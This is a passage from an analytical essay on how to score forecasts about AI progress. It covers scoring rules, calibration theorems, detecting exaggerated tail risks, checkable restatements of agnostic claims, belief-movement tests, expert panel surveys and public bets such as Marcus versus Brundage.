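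More often, the grader doesn't penalize refusals and averages each person's scores over only the questions they answered, which rewards people for picking easy ones. In the earlier example, Ines gave 50% to ten questions and 10% to ten others, and averaged 0.17. If she had answered only the ten she gave 10%, she would have averaged 0.09 without knowing anything more. Her skill over the woman who always said 30% would also have risen, from 0.19 to 0.31, even if both were scored on the same ten questions.

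One way to score a refusal is to fill the blank with the baseline forecast, so that refusing earns neither credit nor blame. Another is to compare people with their rivals on each question, as Metaculus does with its Peer score, and give anyone who stays out a zero. Suppose the other forecasters give an event probability *q* and someone believes it is *p*. Under the Brier score, that person expects to beat the others by (*q* − *p*)² if they answer honestly, which is positive whenever *p* and *q* differ. Someone who stays out is therefore giving up an expected gain, unless they agree with the crowd or don't trust their own disagreement with it. An agnostic who says the crowd's date for AGI is too early has a reason to submit a forecast.

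### Passing a test without knowing anything

A long, well-calibrated record doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a proof that a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject can become calibrated in the long run, whatever happens. One method is to track, for each percentage from 0% to 100%, whether the events given that number have happened too often or too rarely. Events given 0% can't have happened too rarely, and events given 100% can't have happened too often. So there must be either a number that is exactly right so far or two neighbouring numbers, say 30% and 31%, where events given 30% have happened too often and events given 31% too rarely. The forecaster uses the exact number if there is one, and otherwise picks one of the two neighbours at random, weighting the choice so that the errors tend to cancel. This works even against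 an opponent who chooses the events to make the forecasts miscalibrated, as long as the opponent can't see the random choice in advance.

Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem isn't special to calibration. If a test judges one forecaster by the results and nearly always passes somebody who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can nearly always pass it too. Sandroni treated the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, which chooses the outcomes. A forecaster who knew Nature's method, even a method that involved dice, could nearly always pass by reporting the true odds. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a forecaster who doesn't know the method can do just as well by choosing forecasts at random in the right proportions.

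These theorems matter more for what a test can prove than for daily practice. Foster and Vohra's method needs a great many questions, and only 38 in the 2022 tournament had resolved by mid-2025. There is also no sign that anyone forecasting AI has used it. Still, if a forecaster claims to be calibrated, an agnostic can fairly reply that calibration alone shows nothing.

A Brier score is harder to fake, because calibration is only one part of it. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), which continues work by Foster and Sergiu Hart, separates a calibration score from a refinement score, which measures how well someone sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Ines's lead over the woman who always said 30% came entirely from refinement. Someone faking calibration can bring the calibration score close to zero without being able to sort questions as Ines did.

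Comparing rivals on the same questions is an even stronger check. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities can expect to beat a rival by the square of the gap between their forecasts, so a trickster who is usually off by 20 percentage points loses by about 0.04 per question on average. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in 2008 that a simple comparative test can identify which of two experts is informed, if one of them is. If neither is informed, the test only shows which of them did better. This is the case for most AI forecasts, since nobody knows the true probability of AGI by 2035.

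### Probabilities below 1%

In an essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor present a calculation that seems to show that no track record could expose a person who exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same, but never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a grader would need about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, for a 95% chance that F outscores G.

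Their footnote gives the reasoning. Let ε be G's floor of 1%.

1. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of events that are truly below the floor.
2. On those events, F's expected score is better by about ε with the log score and about ε² with the Brier score.
3. Over all events, F's advantage is therefore about ε² or ε³, which is one in ten thousand or one in a million.
4. The scores themselves have a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/*N*).
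5. That has to be much smaller than F's advantage, so *N* must be around 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

This argument is sound for the case it covers. Filling in the constants gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are if anything too low. But they have F and G forecast different sets of events, and nearly all of the variation in step 4 comes from luck in which events each person got and how those events turned out. If F and G forecast the same events, that luck cancels, because their forecasts are identical on 99 questions out of 100.

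The calculation for shared questions starts with an event whose true probability *p* is below ε. G's Brier score minus F's is ε² − *p*² if the event doesn't happen, and 2(ε − *p*) less than that if it does. The average difference is (ε − *p*)² in F's favour, and its variance is 4(ε − *p*)²*p*(1 − *p*). Adding these up over values of *p* from 0 to ε, and counting zero for all the other questions, gives an average lead of ε³/3 per question and a variance of almost exactly ε⁴/3. The lead grows in proportion to *N* and its standard deviation in proportion to √*N*. F is ahead with 95% probability once the lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

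*N* = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) ÷ (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε².

With the log score, F's expected advantage on an event with probability *p* is *p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)). When averaged in the same way, the first term is about −ε²/4 and the second is about ε²/2, so F's average lead is about ε²/4. The variance of the lead is also about ε²/4.

| Shared questions | Average lead | Variance | Formula for *N* | *N* when ε is 1% |
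|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | 10.8/ε² | about 110,000 |
| Brier score | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 | 8.1/ε² | about 80,000 |

A hundred thousand questions is still far more than anyone has answered about AI, but F and G agree on 99% of them, so those questions don't help tell the two apart. If the grader asks only about events that are truly below 1%, the number needed falls a hundredfold, to about 1,100 for the log score and 800 for the Brier score. The grader can do this without knowing the true probabilities, by keeping only the questions on which F said less than 1%. This isn't cherry-picking, because F made those forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

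The formula is only rough for so few questions. The average event in this group has a probability of 0.5%, so a thousand questions will produce about five events. The formula assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is a poor description of a total that depends so heavily on a handful of events. Calculated directly, F's chance of coming out ahead is about 93% instead of 95%.

Gross exaggeration can be detected sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two forecasters, one who puts a risk at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. If both gave those probabilities for 300 similar, independent risks and none happened, the first forecaster would have given that outcome less than a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that systematic exaggeration of rare risks is undetectable.

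Much of their objection still holds. A forecaster's overall record consists mostly of ordinary questions, so it gives almost no evidence about whether their 1% should have been 0.01%. The number of questions needed also grows as the risks shrink. For a floor of one in 10,000, the grader would need roughly 100,000 questions about events rarer than that. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a similar general result that for any distribution, there is another with a different tail whose expected score is arbitrarily close to that of the first. Nobody has even ten resolved questions that resemble human extinction by AI. A policymaker considering a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.1% would need to know whether the risk was 1% or 0.01%, and scores can't establish that.

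Hickman suggests looking instead at who has been right about AI in the short run, since that indicates who understands the technology better. A short-run record is reasonable evidence about the pace of AI progress. It is evidence about extinction only if some argument links the two, and the results of the 2022 tournament didn't support one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score pushes forecasters with a range of estimates to report the higher end, because a wrong 0% gets an infinite penalty. They give a better account in a footnote, where they note that a proper scoring rule rewards reporting the average of the range. Suppose someone thinks a risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. The middle estimate is 0.01%, but the average is 0.34%, 34 times as high. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the middle value might be closer to what we mean by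 a true belief. But if the person faced many unrelated risks of this kind, about 0.34% of them would happen, so the average is the right number to report and to act on. A small chance that the risk is large then dominates the average, and the forecaster has to justify that chance.

An American flu-forecasting competition capped the log score's infinite penalty at 10, and Bracher and colleagues point out that this makes the rule improper. With that cap, anyone who thinks an event's probability is below about 1 in 8,000 does best to report zero.

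The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers, for questions that won't resolve in time or would leave nobody to grade them. In tests on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that it relies on effort bringing people closer to the truth, which they doubt is possible for extinction. They also point out that the tournament has published its medians. Anyone entering a repeat could do well by staying close to 3% or 0.38%, and the estimates would then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

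## How to restate an agnostic claim so that it can be checked

The claim that "nobody can know" can't be scored. But most people who make it also believe something about the next few years, such as that experts will keep disagreeing or that confident forecasters will keep being wrong. If they write that belief down with a date, a measure and a result that would prove it wrong, anyone can check it later.

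| The claim | A version that people can check | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know. | My answers to 40 registered yes-or-no questions about AI, due by the end of 2028, will score no better than 50% on each. | My average Brier score is below 0.22. |
| Nobody is good at this. | On 150 registered questions, due in three to ten years, no group named in advance will beat the trend by more than 10%. | A named group beats it by more than 10%, and luck is an unlikely explanation. |
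| Any number would be a guess. | In 2030, experts' estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 will be about as spread out as in 2022, when the 75th percentile was 48 times the 25th. | The ratio is below 10, among people who wrote down beforehand what would change their minds. |
| It is coming, but nobody can say when. | AGI will arrive by 2075. Meanwhile, dates that experts give in 2027 for 30 other AI milestones will score no better than a fixed rule by the end of 2032. | There is no AGI by 2075, or the experts beat the rule by more than 10%. |
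| It could take three years or a hundred. | The chance is 10% by the end of 2028, 50% by 2038 and 90% by 2126. | No single date can refute it, but the expert panel's curve could score better in 2032 and again in 2037. |

The numbers in the table are examples, and an agnostic who finds them unfair can propose others. The claim "It is coming" needs its own deadline, or the speaker can say "not yet" forever. Someone who says "I don't know" could make that claim come true by answering 50% every time, so the test needs a prize for accuracy.

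Whether estimates converge can be a misleading test of the claim that "any number would be a guess". Estimates could converge because people copied the published medians. They could also stay apart because nothing relevant to extinction happened between 2022 and 2030, which wouldn't show that the numbers were guesses. Participants should therefore say in advance which events would change their estimates. The test also requires asking the same people the same question more than once. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel first did this in spring 2026, when it repeated a 2025 question about AI's effect on society by 2040, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

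A sincere agnostic who has no probability for AGI and doesn't want to invent one can still sign the statement that no group will beat the trend, or that the experts' estimates will stay far apart, because both are about forecasters and not about AI. If they refuse to sign these too, they have given nobody else a reason to ignore the people who do make forecasts.

### A scorecard for "nobody is good at this"

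Suppose an invented agnostic, Tomas, agrees to have this claim tested, and fills in the following card.

| Item | Tomas's entry, 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody can forecast AI three to ten years ahead better than a trend line can. |
| Questions | 50 on what AI can do, 50 on how much people use it and pay for it, 50 on its effects on jobs, health and politics |
| Deadlines | The end of 2029, 2031 and 2036, with a third of the questions due at each |
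| Form | "Will the figure be above *X*?", where *X* is the figure that the past three years' trend implies |
| Baseline | 50% on every question |
| Group | The median answer of the expert panel |
| Margin | A skill of 0.10, which means an average Brier score of 0.225 |
| Refuted if | The panel scores better than 0.225, and luck would produce so large a lead less than 5% of the time |

Each question asks whether AI will run ahead of its trend or fall behind it, so someone who knows only the trend should answer 50%. That answer scores 0.25 whatever happens. Skill scores usually give people a reason to misreport, because the baseline's score varies with the outcome. With a fixed baseline score, honest answers give the best expected skill. Tomas also has to say which years the trend covers, because AI's trends since 2019 and since 2024 lead to very different figures.

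He needs many questions because the differences between good and bad forecasters are small. Take a forecaster who always gives 70% to one side and is right 70% of the time. This person averages 0.21, a lead of 0.04 over the baseline, but the score on a single question is either 0.09 or 0.49, which gives it a standard deviation of about 0.18. To have an 80% chance of showing that such a lead is not luck, the grader needs about

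((1.645 + 0.84) × 0.18 ÷ 0.04)² ≈ 130 questions.

Here are some invented results.

| Subject | Panel's average Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Use and revenue | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Effects on society | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| All 150 questions | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Tomas's claim holds, since the overall skill is below 0.10. But a separate claim about what AI can do would have been refuted, because the panel's lead on those 50 questions is 0.05, about twice the standard error of 0.025. A claim like Cowen's, about the consequences of a technology, would depend on the third row, where the panel did slightly worse than the trend. Tomas can't decide afterwards which row he meant, so he should register a separate claim for each subject if he wants an answer on each.

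Naming more groups makes it easier to refute him by luck. If four groups have no skill and each has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. Each group should therefore have to lead by more than two standard errors. Rules discovered after the event need the same caution. Todd found that forecasters would have done pretty well recently if they had taken what AI company leaders expected within six months and allowed six to eighteen months for it. He derived that rule from the same 18 months it fits, so a grader could enter it on the card in 2027 and see whether it also works on new questions.

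The calculation also assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. This is doubtful for AI, because one surprise can push dozens of figures above trend at once. If the panel's leads on any two questions have a correlation of only 0.1, then 50 questions provide only as much evidence as 50 ÷ (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8, independent ones. The lead of 0.05 would then be smaller than its standard error. Adding questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. It helps more to choose subjects that have little to do with each other and to register a new set of questions every few years.

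The last answers arrive in 2036, but 50 questions are due at the end of 2029, and forecasters have been registering answers about 2030 with the expert panel since 2025. The wait is a drawback of the claim as well as the test, because anyone who says in 2027 that nobody can forecast ten years ahead is relying on a record that took ten years to collect.

### Quantiles in place of a date

A single date leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI overtakes people in 2027, and many readers took that year as their prediction. In November 2025 they added a note to say that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median. For example, if someone gives 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 12% to 2028 and 8% to 2029, with the rest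 spread thinly over later years, the most likely year is 2027 and the median is the end of 2029.

An agnostic can make their claim checkable by stating it as quantiles. If AGI before 2040 would surprise them more than AGI after 2040, their median is later than 2040, and they can try 2060. When they reach a year for which both outcomes would be equally surprising, that year is their median. They can then split each half in the same way to get the quartiles.

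Someone who feels only that AGI is "some decades off" can say "between 2045 and 2060", and a grader can score both ends. This avoids the false precision of a median of 2052, whose last digit implies more than they know. Giving three rounded dates also implies less precision than giving one exact date. A person who can't say whether 2030 or 2130 would be the more surprising year has a very unusual opinion about AI, which is worth knowing.

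Some forecasters mark the ends of their range with events instead of numbers. *Hurtling through 2026* set a low-end and a high-end milestone for each subject. One high-end milestone was that AI would make, from a one-paragraph prompt, an original text adventure with at least ten hours of play as good as a certain admired game. Two AI models that helped with the grading agreed that this had clearly not happened. Such milestones are vivid, but this one depended on the forecaster's own opinion of the games, so nobody else could grade it with confidence.

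### How much forecasts should move

Good forecasts change when news arrives, so the changes in AI forecasts that skeptics often point out do not by themselves show that the forecasts are guesswork. A grader can check whether forecasts change too much without knowing what the right forecast is. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure how far a probability has moved by adding up the squares of its changes, and measure uncertainty by *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

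The proof is short. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's. A rational forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction, since they should have moved already, so the average of *q* is *p*. It follows that

- the expected squared movement, the average of (*q* − *p*)², is the average of *q*² minus *p*²;
- the expected fall in uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*) minus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), is also the average of *q*² minus *p*².

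Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone watching two coin tosses who wants to know whether both will land heads. The probability starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first coin lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

In November 2026, shortly after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, traders changed their minds about another of the Millennium Prize Problems. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz quotes a report that real-money markets on whether someone would settle it before 2028 had gone from 5% to above 50% within a week. Taking 50% as the new price, the movement is

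(0.50 − 0.05)² = 0.2025.

The uncertainty at the start was 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. A rational forecaster who begins at 5% should expect a total movement of 0.0475 over the life of the question. This market moved more than four times as far in a week, and its uncertainty rose to 0.25.

The jump in the P versus NP price doesn't prove that the traders were irrational. Suppose ten such questions all start at 5%, and in the same week nine fall to zero and one rises to 50%. The average price is still 5%, so the forecaster was rational. The average movement is (0.2025 + 9 × 0.0025) ÷ 10, or 0.0225, and the average uncertainty fell from 0.0475 to 0.025, which is also 0.0225. The prices pass the test exactly, even though one question made the same jump as P versus NP and is the one people would write about.

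On a single question, Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect too much movement but not too little. The expected total is 0.0475, so a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total at least 20 times as large, or 0.95. Even if the P versus NP price goes straight from 50% to 0% or 100%, its total, including the earlier rise from 5%, will be about 0.45. The price would have to fall back to 5% and return to 50% twice before it failed the test.

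The test is much stronger with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about 63 questions that start at 5%, including those that drift to zero. They applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than there should have been. People whose forecasts moved too much on one event tended to move too much on others. Prices on a large sports betting exchange passed the test after Augenblick and Rabin removed brief changes that looked like trading noise.

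An agnostic could predict that AI forecasts will do worse than geopolitical forecasts, and that on 100 registered questions by 2030 the AI forecasts' movement will exceed the fall in uncertainty by at least 20%. If the AI forecasts mostly reflect mood, they should move a lot without getting closer to the answer.

When the P versus NP price jumped from 5% to 50%, the odds went from 1:19 to even. That makes sense only if the news was about 19 times as likely assuming someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as assuming nobody does. Mowshowitz thinks the move was an overreaction, but also that 5% had been too low. He considers the markets' 16% for a verified solution in the remaining 37 days of 2026 too high, while their prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 seemed to him too low. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found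 that betting and financial markets overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. So whether traders overreacted depends on how strong a proof in number theory is as evidence about a problem in computer science, which is a question for mathematicians.

Most published AI timelines can't be tested in this way, because people report a median date and not the probability of a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin show that if we don't know how uncertain a forecaster was, any series of estimates of a quantity could be rational. The Metaculus crowd moved its date for general AI from 2049 to 2033 in two years, but that alone is not evidence of irrationality. A long run of revisions in one direction is more suspicious, since a rational forecaster should not be able to predict the next one. Between April and November 2025, three of the people behind *AI 2027* moved their medians later,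 from 2028 to 2030, from 2031 to 2035 and from 2031 to 2033. Their group, the AI Futures Project, subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### Conditional forecasts

Someone can be agnostic about when powerful AI will arrive but have firm views about what it would do, or the reverse. Conditional forecasts separate the two questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI's abilities by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public how likely each scenario was and what the American economy would look like in each.

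| Economists' forecasts of annual growth in GDP | 2025 to 2029 | 2045 to 2049 |
|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| If progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 10th to 90th percentile if progress is rapid | 1.2% to 5.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. AI specialists expected faster growth from it than the economists did, at 5.3% a year in the late 2040s.

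Karger and colleagues could check the answers against each other years before any of the forecasts resolved. If growth is 2.5% overall and 3.5% in a scenario with a 14% chance, it must average about 2.3% in the others, because 0.14 × 3.5 + 0.86 × 2.3 ≈ 2.5. (This is approximate because it treats medians as averages.) The researchers asked respondents to revise answers that contradicted one another. A person who says that AI will probably transform the economy, and also that growth will stay at 2.5%, has to drop one claim or explain how both could be true.

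They also found that the experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do, and much less because they disagreed about how soon it would exist. This supports a version of Cowen's agnosticism. Even if economists knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030, they would still disagree about growth in the late 2040s nearly as much as they do now. An agnostic could therefore predict, for example, that in 2030 the economists' range for growth under rapid progress will still be at least six points wide.

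Graders can score a conditional forecast only if they can tell whether its condition was met. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, gives dates that apply only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If the dates pass without the predicted events, the forecasters can say that companies went more slowly than they could have, and nobody will be able to show otherwise. They could fix this by using a condition that outsiders can check, such as "if no government limits the size of training runs before 2029".

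### Signposts that opponents agree on

In July 2025, a workshop at a research centre in Washington brought together people who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and people who expect it to spread gradually, like electricity. Over two days they looked for near-term events on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. In a later joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and others agreed that AI with all the abilities of top human workers would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of that year.

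The more two sides disagree about an event's probability, the more its outcome helps to decide between them. If one side gives an event 80% and the other gives it 20%, its occurrence multiplies the odds in favour of the first side by four. If both give it 60%, the odds stay the same, however dramatic the event is. Suppose an undecided observer wants odds of 20 to 1 before choosing a side. If one side's probabilities are right, the observer would need about four events on average when the sides give 80% and 20%, and about 150 when they give 60% and 50%.

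So three years in which both sides' forecasts come true will be little evidence of which side is right about the 2030s. The signposts have to be events on which the sides differ, and the joint statement contains one. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view of AI as a normal technology will have failed if AI with all the abilities of top workers is developed and in use within a decade. Their opponents think such AI is more likely than not to arrive in that time, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Testing this disagreement could take the full decade, but the two sides have said that they are working together on measures that would show sooner which of them is right.

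Some of the statement's wording would need to change before anyone could score it. It says it is "possible" that AI will saturate the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that none of its signatories would be very surprised if AI still struggled with simple tasks at the end of 2029. Both claims remain true whatever happens. Each signatory could have attached a probability to each claim without removing anything from the statement, and readers could then have compared the probabilities.

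The statement also predicts that in early 2029, AI systems will not be able to discover new science independently. It will be hard to agree on what "independently" means, and people already disagree about it in the case of the Riemann proof. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. Alpöge himself gives Claude much more of the credit. A checkable signpost would specify how much help is allowed, for example at most one page of instructions from non-specialists.

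The AI Futures Project also compares events with its *AI 2027* scenario. By mid-2026 it judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario had predicted. This practice is useful, though critics of the scenario should help do the measuring.

### Questions that a panel's opinion settles

Some questions can't be answered with a statistic, and even precise questions can depend on people's judgement. For example, AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute won't award the prize until mathematicians understand the proof, even though a computer has checked it.

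The expert panel planned to settle one of its broadest questions by a vote of its own members. Its survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030. The first version of the panel's report wrongly stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. titotal worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

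Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to say "rapid" if it isn't. Three reasonable questions then each have a different answer.

| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| What share of the panel will say "rapid", if a grader squares the errors? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36% |
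| What share will say "rapid", if a grader doesn't square them? | 20% |

The panel's scoring squared the errors, so 36% would have been her best answer. But few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and nobody can now tell how many others did. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The 28% for slow progress is also a predicted share of votes, so neither figure should be quoted as a probability.

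Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, defended the design. He argued that people will still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, so a direct question could never be scored, and that a whole panel's judgement is more trustworthy than any one member's. He imagined a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his colleagues will say may still be useful, even though his own opinion is worthless. titotal replied that the prediction alone is ambiguous, because someone who says that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance or that the panellists answer at random. titotal would ask for the person's own probability first, then one or two scoreable questions about the panel. This seems clearly better and takes only a few more minutes.

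titotal also stressed that this was one question out of 18 and left most of the findings standing. Bouchard had a further complaint, that the slow scenario was already ambitious. It included robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, and somebody who doubted that had no slower option to choose. In software, AI has already gone beyond the slow scenario, while the robots are still in doubt. A respondent who expects both has to force two forecasts into one box.

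Reciprocal scoring, which the 2022 tournament used for questions such as extinction, applies the same idea. Two groups forecast separately, and each person's score depends on how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone believes the other group is trying to find the truth, the best way to predict its median is to try to find the truth as well. The incentive fails without that belief. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%, but expects a group of sceptics to have a median of about 0.4%, gets a better score by reporting 0.4%.

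That limitation could be useful for testing agnostics. Tomas might have no opinion about extinction, but he could predict the 25th and 75th percentiles of the experts' answers in 2030, and reciprocal scoring would show whether he understands how much they disagree. If he claims the estimates are arbitrary, he should at least be able to predict how widely they will vary.

### Bets

Two people who bet against each other must agree on a deadline and a rule for deciding who wins, which are most of what a claim needs to be checkable. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* listed ten tasks for a bet between Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic about current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, but others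 are well beyond most people, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help.

If Brundage wins, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If Marcus wins, Brundage will give $20,000. Taken at face value, the bet is attractive to Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 91% (20 ÷ 22), and to Marcus if he thinks Brundage's chance is anywhere below that. Marcus's acceptance is therefore almost no evidence of how confident he is, and they warned against inferring his beliefs from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity.

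The bet has a little over a year left. In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks. But he is one of the two parties to the bet, and a panel of judges with broad discretion will decide it. They may well disagree with him about the easier tasks, such as summarising a novel and answering questions about it. On the harder ones, the argument about Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof suggests how they might read "little or no human involvement". In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, some two years before the proof, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

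Other bets depend less on taste. The AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms, which include a score above 80% on a mathematics benchmark and a robot that empties a dishwasher in less than 120% of the time a person takes. Almost anyone could check these. But it is hard to write rules this precise for the things people most want to know about AI, and the result of a bet on a benchmark may be weak evidence about them.

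Refusing a bet is weak evidence about what a person believes. Marcus says he twice offered Elon Musk a million-dollar bet against Musk's predictions and got no reply, which might mean that Musk doubts them or only that he doesn't answer Marcus. Many people don't gamble, and an agnostic with a range of probabilities can decline both sides of a bet on AGI without contradiction. Agnostics could instead join Tomas in betting on whether forecasters can beat a trend line. Anyone who is sure that nobody can should be glad to back the trend line.

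Marcus and Brundage could learn more from their bet by asking the judges to publish the number of tasks done. Marcus wins whether AI does none of the ten tasks or seven of them, though those would be very different outcomes. *2025 in AI predictions* records his forecast that no single system would manage more than four by the end of 2025. A count each December would have shown how quickly the total was rising, whoever won.
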